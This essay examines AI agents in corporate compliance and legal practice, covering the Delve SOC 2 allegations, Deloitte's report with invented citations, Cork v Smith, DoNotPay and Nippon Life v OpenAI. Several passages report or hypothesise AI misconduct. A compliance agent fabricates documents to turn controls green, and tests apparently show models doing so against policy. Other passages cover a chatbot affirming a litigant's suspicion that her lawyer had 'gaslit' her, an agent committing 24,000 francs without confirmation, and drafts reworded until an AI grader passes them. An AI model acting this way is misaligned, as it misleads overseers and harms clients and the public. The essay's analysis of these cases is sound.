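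Hui Chen, who had advised the US Justice Department on compliance programmes, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School argued in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018) that companies measure the wrong things when they assess their own programmes. The usual example is the share of employees who finished a training course. A completion rate of 95% shows that the company can get people to finish courses, but not that anyone learned anything or behaved differently. It shows even less now that an employee can have an AI agent click through the course and pass the quiz.

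### Programmes that changed conduct

Some programmes do work, and the studies that find an effect suggest when to expect one. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves. Sites were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record were much less likely to keep it. Self-policing therefore worked best at the sites that needed it least, and it depended on outside scrutiny of what the sites did.

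*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to raise the share of women and Black employees in management. Making particular people responsible for the result, for example through a committee or a dedicated member of staff, did the most, and training worked better where such people existed. The study measured who became a manager, not violations, but it is still one of the better pieces of evidence that a named, answerable person makes a programme effective. This is a reason for caution about letting an agent take over a compliance officer's work and leave her with only the title.

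### When records become cheap

An authority that cannot see a company's conduct has to judge its records. Those records help distinguish honest companies from dishonest ones only if they are harder for the dishonest ones to produce. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued, using education and jobs as his example, that a signal separates good candidates from bad ones only if the bad ones find it too difficult or expensive to copy.

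Suppose being seen as compliant is worth $500,000 a year to a company in extra contracts and lower penalties, and working controls cost $300,000 a year. A company with controls can document them by hand for another $50,000, because the approvals and test results already exist. A company without controls has to invent the records, including thousands of approvals with matching dates and amounts, and find employees who will sign them and keep quiet. That costs $700,000.

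| Per year | Company with working controls | Company that fakes them |
|---|---|---|
| Value of looking compliant | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of the controls | $300,000 | $0 |
| Cost of records made by hand | $50,000 | $700,000 |
| **Gain with records made by hand** | **$150,000** | **–$200,000** |
| Cost of records made by an agent | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Gain with records made by an agent** | **$195,000** | **$495,000** |

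When people write the records, faking them loses money, so a full set of records is good evidence of working controls. Once an agent writes them for $5,000 either way, a company that fakes them comes out $300,000 ahead of an honest one, because it avoids the cost of the controls. If one company in five has no controls, the authority sees perfect records from all five and learns nothing from them. The share of fakers will probably also rise, because any company that ran its controls only for the benefits has a reason to stop.

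The agent also removes the risk that an employee who would have had to sign will refuse or tell someone, as any of WorldCom's accountants could have done.

Agents can make inspection cheaper too. Suppose a regulator has $1 million a year to inspect 1,000 companies, and a company caught faking compliance pays $4 million. If inspecting a company's conduct costs $100,000, the regulator can inspect ten companies. A company that fakes compliance then has a 1% chance of being caught, and its expected penalty of $40,000 is far less than the $300,000 it gains by faking. If agents cut the cost of an inspection to $10,000, the regulator can inspect 100 companies, and the expected penalty rises to $400,000, which is more than the gain. The outcome therefore depends on whether agents make inspection cheaper as fast as they make records cheaper, and on whether inspectors examine any evidence the company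 did not write.

Real companies are less calculating than this, and many run their controls because their managers want to obey the law. The example also exaggerates how safe the old system was, because template policies and pre-filled forms had made some kinds of records easy to produce long before agents arrived.

### The allegations against Delve

The best-known recent dispute over records that are easy to produce concerns Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software. Many businesses will not buy software from a company that lacks a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's security controls. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Delve promised to use AI agents to get customers these reports much faster.

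In March 2026 an anonymous writer who said they worked for one of Delve's customers accused Delve of faking compliance (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer reported that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed draft reports for hundreds of customers. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices for threats. Some drafts included the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had described its own systems. All 259 Type II reports stated that certain controls could not be tested because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to these reports, none of the companies had had a security incident or lost a customer, and the sentence about security incidents was missing the same word every time.

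The writer also alleged that customers could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that the audit firms signed whatever they received. Delve first quoted $15,000 for the SOC 2 process, then lowered the price to $6,000 and included a second certification and a security test when the writer's company threatened to go to a competitor. If the allegations are true, a customer could pay $6,000 for a signal that other businesses treated as proof of compliance.

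Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, writing that it does not issue compliance reports and that licensed auditors test the controls independently and write the final opinions. It said overlap between reports was expected because they draw on standard control lists and templates that the auditors supply. It described the minutes and policies as starting points that customers must correct. The chief executive later apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik announced that the company would offer free repeat audits, remove some audit firms from its network and halt any automation that touches the audit process. He also wrote that the evidence pointed to a targeted cyberattack by someone who had bought the product under false pretences,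 and that the posts mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context.

Delve's explanation is adequate for the identical descriptions of controls, since many small software companies do use the same ones. It is less convincing for the identical test results, because it is hard to believe that none of 259 companies lost a customer. But the accusations remain allegations. The leaked documents were drafts, which the auditors could have rewritten before signing, and the writer is not a neutral witness, having knowingly adopted false policies and kept quiet when they misled a prospective customer. Comparing the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' own working papers would do much to settle the matter.

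False claims in a document can spread without anyone deciding to lie. Delve offered an AI tool that filled in the security questionnaires that large buyers send to suppliers, and it answered about 70% of the questions for the writer's company. By the writer's account, the tool relied on the company's adopted policies, so its answers to buyers described security measures that did not exist. Kaushik cites the same 70% as evidence that the AI works. Both can be right, because a tool can answer most of the questions in line with the documents and still be wrong about the company.

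The writer says the rest of the product contained hardly any AI, while Kaushik points to more than 600 automated tests. If the writer is right, templates were enough to mass-produce compliance. An agent could produce far more convincing forgeries, giving each company its own risks, its own meeting minutes and a plausible handful of failed tests.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2 reports, and its members' firms review each other's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which does not name Delve, explains that reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly fast audits, may compare several reports, often about five. This should work well against copied templates, but it will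 not catch an agent that words every report differently. To catch that, reviewers would have to check a few of the reported tests against the client's own systems.

The AICPA has continued to revise its advice. The October 2026 headlines on its *Audit & Assurance* page include a proposal to update the SOC 2 criteria and guidance for auditors on the use of AI.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally exposed. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, agrees with security teams that now want independent checks before they accept Delve-related reports, but it blames a wider habit of trusting documents that describe a single period. The habit resembles what Meyer and Rowan described. By deepdelver's account, several large buyers never opened the report and only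 recorded that the supplier had one.

### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

The problem was different at Deloitte's Australian firm, which did the work but cited some evidence that was not real. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations, and published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then found references to academic papers that did not exist. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), the report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

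In an email released by the department (DEWR), a deputy secretary forwarded a journalist's questions to Deloitte, called the allegations serious and asked for an answer by the end of the day. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model.

According to CFO Dive, Deloitte repaid more than A$97,000, a little over a fifth of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. The *Fortune* article *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) gives the same contract price in US dollars. In a letter of apology dated October 14, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but did not mention AI.

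In one sense accountability worked. The department knew whom to ask, the firm's chief executive answered in her own name, and the firm lost money. But nobody the government had paid to check the report found the errors. An outsider found them because he happened to know the subject and looked up the sources. Deloitte had review procedures, and a client who asked to see them before signing would have been reassured, but could not have learned from them whether anyone would follow them on this report.

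This kind of review checks whether a system treats people lawfully, so a false quotation from a judge can do more harm there than in an ordinary consulting report. The department maintained that the recommendations had not changed. They may well have been sound, but a reader who finds one invented source has to check the other references before relying on them.

### Testing what people do

The same abilities that make it easier for AI agents to produce records also make it easier for them to test conduct. An agent can check every payment instead of a sample, and it can also examine how people gave their approvals. If a manager approved 200 payments in ten minutes, she spent an average of three seconds on each, so the control existed only on paper. A human tester would rarely have time to notice this.

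Software can also compare what an organisation writes about itself with what its systems do. In *MAPS* (2019), Zimmeck and colleagues used machine learning to read the privacy policies of more than a million Android apps, and analysed the apps' code to see what data the apps could collect. No regulator could have read that many policies, let alone the code. About 12% of the apps had at least one potential problem involving location data, often because the policy did not mention a practice that the code contained. The method does not depend on the developer's honesty, but it finds only potential violations, since code that can collect a phone's location may never run.

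AI systems are much better at the first half of that job, reading the document. In *Large language models: a new approach for privacy policy analysis at scale* (2024), Rodriguez and colleagues had language models such as ChatGPT identify the data practices that privacy policies describe. The best set-up scored above 93% on a measure that falls when a model misses practices or reports ones that are not there. That is accurate enough to sort thousands of policies, and newer models are probably better. But a regulator cannot tell from the score whether a company does what its policy describes.

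Marino and colleagues tested a harder kind of judgement in *AIReg-Bench* (2025). They had legal experts and language models score 120 extracts from the kind of technical documents that companies would have to write under the European Union's AI Act, based on how well each extract complied. The best models came close to the experts' scores. But the researchers had used an AI model to write the extracts, which did not describe real companies. The study therefore also showed that AI can produce compliance documents realistic enough for lawyers to assess. An AI system could correctly give such a document a perfect score even if the company it describes does not comply with the Act.

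Keeping evidence is the other clear benefit. A human tester often writes up her work weeks later from memory, whereas software records each check as it happens, so an investigator can repeat the test two years later.

### Documents or conduct

The same agent can produce compliance on paper or compliance in fact, depending largely on how the company measures the agent's success. Suppose a compliance department tells its agent to get every control on a list to green by the end of March. For each control without evidence, the agent can either find out whether the control works or write a document that satisfies the list. Writing the document is faster and gets the same score. The tests of agents under pressure described earlier suggest that some models would do this even where a policy forbids it.

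A better target is whether the agent's findings hold up under a check it does not control. Each quarter, the company could pick 20 controls at random, have a person test them in practice, and count how often the agent had rated a failing control green. To measure training, it could send the accounts department a few fake invoices that lack a second approval, instead of counting completed courses. If employees pay three out of ten before the course and one out of ten after it, the course probably helped, though with numbers this small the company should repeat the test before drawing conclusions. It would also have to tell employees that it runs these tests, since staff who feel tricked may stop reporting real problems.

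Whether the agent may report bad results matters as much as what it measures. It needs a way to decline to grade a control, and managers have to accept bad grades. If a division that reports 30 exceptions ranks below one that reports none, its manager has a reason to change the agent's instructions until the agent reports none too. According to deepdelver, Delve's staff reassured customers that no client had ever failed an audit. A buyer should treat that as a warning, because an audit that nobody fails can't distinguish compliant companies from noncompliant ones.

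Companies also have a legal reason not to look for violations. Opponents in litigation and regulators can often demand an agent's log, which would show that the company knew about every violation the agent found, including any it did not fix. Some lawyers will therefore advise against testing everything. Regulators could weaken this incentive by treating violations that a company found and fixed much more leniently than those it could have found but did not look for. The Justice Department's guidance already moves in this direction by telling prosecutors to consider whether a compliance programme works in practice, but it leaves a great deal to their judgement.

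The examiner's own use of AI can undo all of this. Suppose a regulator has an AI model read the risk assessments that companies submit, and a faulty assessment has a 5% chance of passing. A company can run its draft past a similar model, reword it until a version passes, and submit that one. If each version has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of 30 versions passes is 1 – 0.95^30, or nearly 80%. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since staff may think they are only improving the wording. A human examiner can be fooled too, but a company can't test 30 drafts on her before submitting one.

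Examiners should therefore use AI mainly on information that the company did not write, such as bank records, customer complaints, sensor readings and the results of unannounced visits. They should also keep some questions private, because publishing the whole checklist helps honest companies prepare but also gives an agent an exact target.

A more basic condition is who chooses and pays the examiner, and the best evidence comes from an experiment that did not involve AI. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. For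 a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

Symbolic compliance never produces that last result. The factories' managers cut emissions without new policies or training, because the numbers in the report had begun to depend on actual emissions. When a compliance vendor supplies both the documents and a list of friendly auditors, the arrangement is much closer to Gujarat's old system, whichever vendor runs it. Giving those auditors better AI would not fix it, just as better instruments would not have helped the auditors in Gujarat.

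## Who is liable when an agent's work causes loss

Fines go to a court or a government, and awards of legal fees go to the other side, so a client who has lost money because of an agent's mistake usually has to sue the lawyer for negligence to recover it. The lawyer's insurer may pay, and the firm may then try to pass the cost on to the company that supplied the agent.

### What the client has to prove

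Suppose a company buys a manufacturer for $40 million. Its law firm has an agent summarise the manufacturer's 4,000 contracts. The summary of the contract with the largest customer omits a clause that lets the customer leave if the manufacturer changes hands. The customer leaves, and the business turns out to be worth only $31 million. The buyer has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the lawyer owed the buyer reasonable care. Lawyers rarely dispute this when their own client sues.
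- **Breach:** she did less than a reasonably careful lawyer would have done. The missing clause does not prove this by itself, since careful lawyers miss things too.
- **Causation:** the buyer would have acted differently if it had known. If the seller had already mentioned the clause and the buyer went ahead anyway, the claim fails.
- **Loss:** if the buyer would have walked away, it lost $9 million. If it would have bargained the price down to $35 million, it lost $5 million.

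Causation is often the hardest part of a claim over a lawyer's mistake in a lawsuit. American courts generally make the client prove that he would have won the original case. English courts can instead award the value of a lost chance, so a client who lost a 40% chance of winning £100,000 may recover £40,000. Under either approach, the client in *Mata* would have struggled to blame the invented cases for his defeat, because the judge dismissed his suit as out of time and real cases would probably not have saved it.

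### Reasonable care when an agent does the work

Perrault, a tax disputes lawyer at the London firm Stewarts, says courts are not creating a separate standard of care for work done with AI. She expects most negligence claims to come from subtle defects, such as a summary that omits an important qualification, because invented cases are easier to spot. A court may then ask whether a reasonably competent solicitor using the same tool would have noticed the defect.

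*Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) is an early sign of how English judges will approach liability for an agent's work, although the case concerned misleading a court, not negligence. The law firm Pinsent Masons had applied for a routine order to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases, and the judge asked what power a court had to release the practitioner from liability as a liquidator. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting, which produced the text of a rule that does not exist. When the junior asked for the exact wording, the reply included a warning to check it on the government's legislation website. Later replies repeated the warning, but the judge found no sign that the junior had followed it.

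A partner approved the letter about an hour after receiving it. A senior associate then gave it only a cursory look because the partner had already approved it. Neither knew that the junior had used AI. When the judge could not find the quoted rule and asked about it, the firm sent an explanation, also drafted by the junior with AI, that the quotation was a summary of several provisions.

Mullen accepted that the two supervisors had not meant to mislead the court, but wrote that both should have checked the quotation. The firm reported itself to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs, including the cost of new solicitors. The clients were lucky that the sums were small and the firm offered to pay.

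The judgment suggests that a supervisor could not defend a negligence claim by saying she did not know about the AI. The firm's policy would also help a client who sued, since it required a qualified person to check all client work produced with AI. The 59 pages of conversations with the program would help too, since they gave the judge a nearly minute-by-minute account of what the junior had asked and ignored.

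How much checking is reasonable depends on what is at stake. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a rough test, under which a person is careless to skip a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Suppose a lawyer would need an hour, worth $300, to read a contract, and there is a 1% chance that the agent's summary omits something important. For the largest customer's contract, P × L is 1% of $9 million, or $90,000, so she should have read it. For a contract that could cost the buyer at most $5,000, it is $50, and relying on the summary is reasonable. Courts use the test as a guide and seldom do the arithmetic. But a firm that has never tested its agent would find it hard to argue that P was low.

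Firms also cannot assume that a common practice is a careful one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the owner responsible anyway because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a firm could not excuse skipping a check by showing that its competitors skip it too. The decision could also hurt firms that avoid agents. Perrault thinks responsible use of AI may become part of the expected standard, and a client could then complain that a lawyer read 60 contracts by hand when an agent could have searched all 4,000.

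### One mistake and 200 clients

A lawyer who misreads a lease usually harms one client, but an agent can repeat the same misreading for many clients before anyone notices. If an English firm wrongly instructed its agent to treat a certain clause as harmless, and 200 clients who signed leases containing it lost £50,000 each, the total loss would be £10 million.

The SRA requires every firm it regulates to carry insurance, with minimum cover of £3 million per claim for a firm that is a company. Under the SRA's standard terms, losses that arise from one act or omission count as one claim. The insurer would argue that the faulty instruction was a single act, so the clients would share £3 million and recover 30% of their losses. The clients would argue that each lease no lawyer read was a separate omission, so the policy would cover their losses in full.

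Similar mistakes also count as one claim if the matters are related. The UK Supreme Court held in *AIG v Woodman* (2017) that related matters must fit together in some way. Leases for 200 strangers probably do not. If the claims are separate, the firm pays its excess (the part of each claim it bears itself) 200 times. At £10,000 per claim, that is £2 million unless the policy caps the total.

Some malpractice insurers have begun to exclude or limit cover for more autonomous uses of AI, according to ACEDS's *Agentic AI Liability*, while others warn that relying on AI without checking it could affect cover. The article advises firms to tell their insurers early how they use agents. It gives firms good reason to read their own policies, but it is poor evidence of how common these exclusions are because it names no insurer and quotes no policy.

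English insurers cannot add such an exclusion to the compulsory cover, because the SRA's terms specify which exclusions they may use. Most American states do not require lawyers to have malpractice insurance, and an exclusion there could leave the client with a good claim against a firm that cannot pay it. The parties would probably also argue about what "autonomous" means, since definitions vary widely.

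### Passing the loss to the vendor

A firm that has compensated a client may want the money back from the company that supplied the agent. The contract is the first obstacle, because software vendors commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees and disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of the output. Under such a limit, a firm that pays $100,000 a year for an agent would recover about 1% of the $9 million that the manufacturer's buyer lost. ACEDS reports that some firms now negotiate for shared responsibility, the right to audit the vendor, and help in tracing errors. A three-lawyer firm will usually have to accept the standard terms. The client has no contract with the vendor.

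Product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, rarely helps either. It developed around cases such as exploding bottles and faulty brakes, and in most American states a person who has lost only money cannot use it. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the directive takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. But the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for overpaying for a company.

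A claim for negligent misrepresentation can cover purely financial loss. In the United States, it requires that the vendor carelessly supplied false information in the course of business to guide others, and that someone justifiably relied on it and lost money (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). Justified reliance is hard for a lawyer to prove, because courts and bars have told lawyers since 2023 not to trust unchecked citations. A lawyer would have a better claim over a specific statement about accuracy. Suppose a vendor advertises that its agent finds 99% of change-of-ownership clauses when its own tests show 90%. A firm that used that figure to decide how many contracts to read relied on it reasonably.

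Neither the vendor nor the firm can avoid liability by blaming the agent. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, as Yao explains, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

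### A proposal based on how the answer looked

Yao proposes that when a professional follows an AI system's advice, fault should depend largely on whether the system's interface gave her what she needed to question it. *Mata* serves as the main example, and the proposal divides it into two scenarios:

1. The interface presents invented cases as if it had retrieved them from a database, with no sources, signs of uncertainty or prompts to verify. The developer may then be liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the lawyer's reliance is easier to understand.
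2. The interface labels the citations as unverified generated text and tells the lawyer to check them in a legal database, but she files them anyway. The lawyer then bears the primary responsibility.

*Cork v Smith* is a good test because the whole conversation survives. It mostly matches the second scenario, since the program repeatedly told the junior to check the rule. But when it first mentioned the invented provision, it gave no such warning and stated that the rule "expressly includes" a power of release. It later wrongly told the junior that the quotation had come from the junior's own message. Yao would have courts classify each step separately, so a judge could fault the vendor for those replies and still hold the firm responsible for the letter. That seems right, though it would not reduce the firm's liability much, because the losses came from sending the letter.

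The proposal's weakness is that a vendor could easily attach the same warning to every answer, and lawyers would soon stop reading it. Yao concedes that displays of uncertainty may overwhelm people and that users may get used to confirming actions without thinking. A warning should therefore count in the vendor's favour only if it distinguishes one answer from another, for example by marking the two citations out of thirty that the agent could not find. The proposal is also less useful for omissions, which leave nothing to mark as uncertain.

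For agents that act on their own, Yao asks whether the user chose the step that caused the harm. In one reported case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under Yao's proposal, the developer or the company that deployed the agent may be liable if the agent could make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. A law firm whose intake agent sends engagement letters is often both user and deployer, so this rule would help it little. The proposal's rule on evidence would help more, because it would let courts count missing or incomplete logs against whoever controlled the logging, often the vendor.

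### Services with no reviewing lawyer

Many people use legal AI without a lawyer they could sue. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", sold subscriptions to a service that wrote demand letters and started cases in small claims courts. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a complaint alleging that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and had not retained any lawyers to check its quality. The FTC also said the company had advertised that it could find legal violations on a small business's website using only an email address.

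DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in January 2025, requires it to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, it may not say that its service performs like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence. The order does not stop DoNotPay from selling legal help without a lawyer, and it does not compensate a subscriber for a claim that failed because of a badly written letter.

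The DoNotPay order still appears to be in force, although the FTC has become less strict about AI companies. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, because the case had relied largely on how customers might misuse the tool, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. The DoNotPay case is stronger because it concerned the company's own advertisements.

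A lawsuit in Chicago raises the question of whether a chatbot's maker can be liable to the user's opponent in a legal dispute. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the settlement prevented her from reopening the claim. She allegedly gave ChatGPT his messages and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and after it agreed, she dismissed her lawyers. According to the complaint, as reported in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she used ChatGPT to file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight other papers, and then to bring a new lawsuit.

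The insurer, Nippon Life, sued OpenAI in March 2026. It accuses the company of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its losses and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Nippon Life could not simply sue for negligence as a client would, because even a human lawyer does not normally owe the opposing party a duty of care.

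In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible for what they file (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) has the docket history). It also argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that the company knew about the conversations because it monitors them. The monitoring argument is weak unless OpenAI's staff or systems noticed the settlement, because OpenAI can check conversations for dangerous content without learning about a user's contracts.

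The judge does not appear to have ruled yet. The claim of unlicensed practice is the most important for other AI companies, but *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) points out that Nippon Life did not base it on the most obvious law, a 1917 Illinois statute that forbids corporations to provide legal services. It relied instead on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. OpenAI could therefore win on the wording of that law without settling the broader question. Kalish also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice while describing it as a system that predicts words. The two descriptions are compatible, since a law library also helps people without intending anything. The better argument against OpenAI is that ChatGPT, unlike a library, writes the motion.

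Dela Torre's lawyer told her that the case was over, as a gatekeeper should. A chatbot that agrees with a disappointed client removes that protection for the other side, which then has to pay lawyers to answer each filing. But a broad ruling against OpenAI could take legal help away from people with good cases who cannot afford a lawyer. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so the true share may be higher or lower.

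Litigants who use a chatbot instead of a solicitor bear most of the risk. If the chatbot misses a deadline or invents a case, the litigant loses the claim or pays the sanction, with no insurer and no realistic claim against the provider. Perrault notes that if they later hire a solicitor who adopts the chatbot's analysis, the solicitor becomes responsible for it.

### Law firms built around AI

The SRA has taken a different approach by licensing the service as a law firm, as it did with Garfield.Law. The firm handles business debts of up to £10,000, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The Law Gazette reports that approval took eight months. The SRA checked how the firm would review its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest, and required closer oversight of claims in the first phase.

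If Garfield sends a defective claim, the client can sue a firm that has compulsory insurance, and the SRA can discipline a named solicitor who is responsible for "all the system outputs". A DoNotPay subscriber had neither protection. The drawback is that the SRA's conditions keep Garfield's service narrow and less autonomous than many agents ordinary firms already use.

In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second firm of this kind, LawFairy, which analyses eligibility for visas and citizenship. In April, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Future of law* that no other country had followed the same approach. Immigration will be a harder test than debt collection, because someone can lose their home or job over a wrong answer about a visa, and money may not make up for it. The SRA has also used a lighter method. In April 2025 it granted a two-year waiver that lets solicitors employed by the company Valla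 manage claims with the help of AI.

### Registered agents and responsible firms

Licensing works when a service is willing to become a law firm, but agents also act for companies that have no such licence and that deal with each other's agents. For these cases, Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry that would link each AI system to one or more identified legal persons, whether companies or individuals. Each registered system would carry a machine-readable statement of its authority, and software would check every action against that statement before the action took effect. If the owner or an authority revoked the registration, the agent would lose its authority to act.

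If an unknown agent accepted a settlement offer by email, a registry would let the other side quickly look up who was responsible for the agent and whether it had authority to settle. A registry would add less when a law firm uses the agent, because the client already knows whom to sue. It would also not guarantee payment, since the registered owner could be a company with no assets. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including agents outside the system. They also argue that strict liability for anyone who deploys an agent would discourage people from using agents unless there is a way to manage and insure the risk. Requiring proof of insurance at registration, as many countries do for cars, would address both the risk of non-payment and the need for insurance.

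Bana and Mandou-Berranger, in *AI, lawyers and law firms*, want to move responsibility from individual lawyers to their firms. They argue that individual lawyers cannot supervise an agent that takes over work from office administrators, although their duty of diligence still applies. Firms should therefore run audits, set risk thresholds, train everyone on the systems they use and decide which tasks need human control. Training records would also help firms anticipate negligence claims and decide whether to buy more insurance.

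Firm-wide responsibility matches how negligence claims already work, because the client usually sues the firm and not the junior solicitor. It would matter most in discipline, where the junior, called Lawyer A in the *Cork v Smith* judgment, may be treated more harshly than the people who chose the program. The risk is that firm-wide responsibility becomes a policy that nobody applies when checking a particular letter. Pinsent Masons' policy required checks, but two supervisors still approved the invented rule.

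The arrangements differ most in whether the same people explain the work, pay for its mistakes and have the power to stop it:

| Arrangement | Who explains | Who pays | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm that uses an agent | The lawyer and her supervisors | The firm and its insurer, rarely the vendor | The firm, if someone reviews the work before it goes out |
| AI-based law firm such as Garfield | Named solicitors | The firm and its compulsory insurance | The client at each step, the firm, or the SRA |
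| Robot lawyer sold to the public | The company, about its advertising | The user, apart from any refund | The user; a regulator can restrict the advertising |
| General chatbot used by someone without a lawyer | The litigant | The litigant, and often the opponent | The litigant, the judge, or the provider by changing the product |
| Registered agent (proposed) | The registered owner | The registered owner, if it has money | The owner, or an authority that revokes the registration |
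| Firm-level responsibility (proposed) | The firm's managers | The firm and its insurer | The managers |

Garfield's arrangement is the strongest of those in use, but the claims it handles are too small to show how well it would work after a $9 million mistake. The largest gap is in the fourth row, where the litigant has to explain filings she may not understand and the company best able to change the product pays nothing. A legislature could narrow the gap by requiring a named responsible person and insurance from any service that prepares and files court papers for the public. A general chatbot would be harder to cover, because people also use it for unrelated tasks and its maker may not know that a user is in court. The legislature could still require the chatbot to warn people who ask for a motion that a judge can penalise them for false citations, and that a signed settlement may prevent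 them from suing at all.
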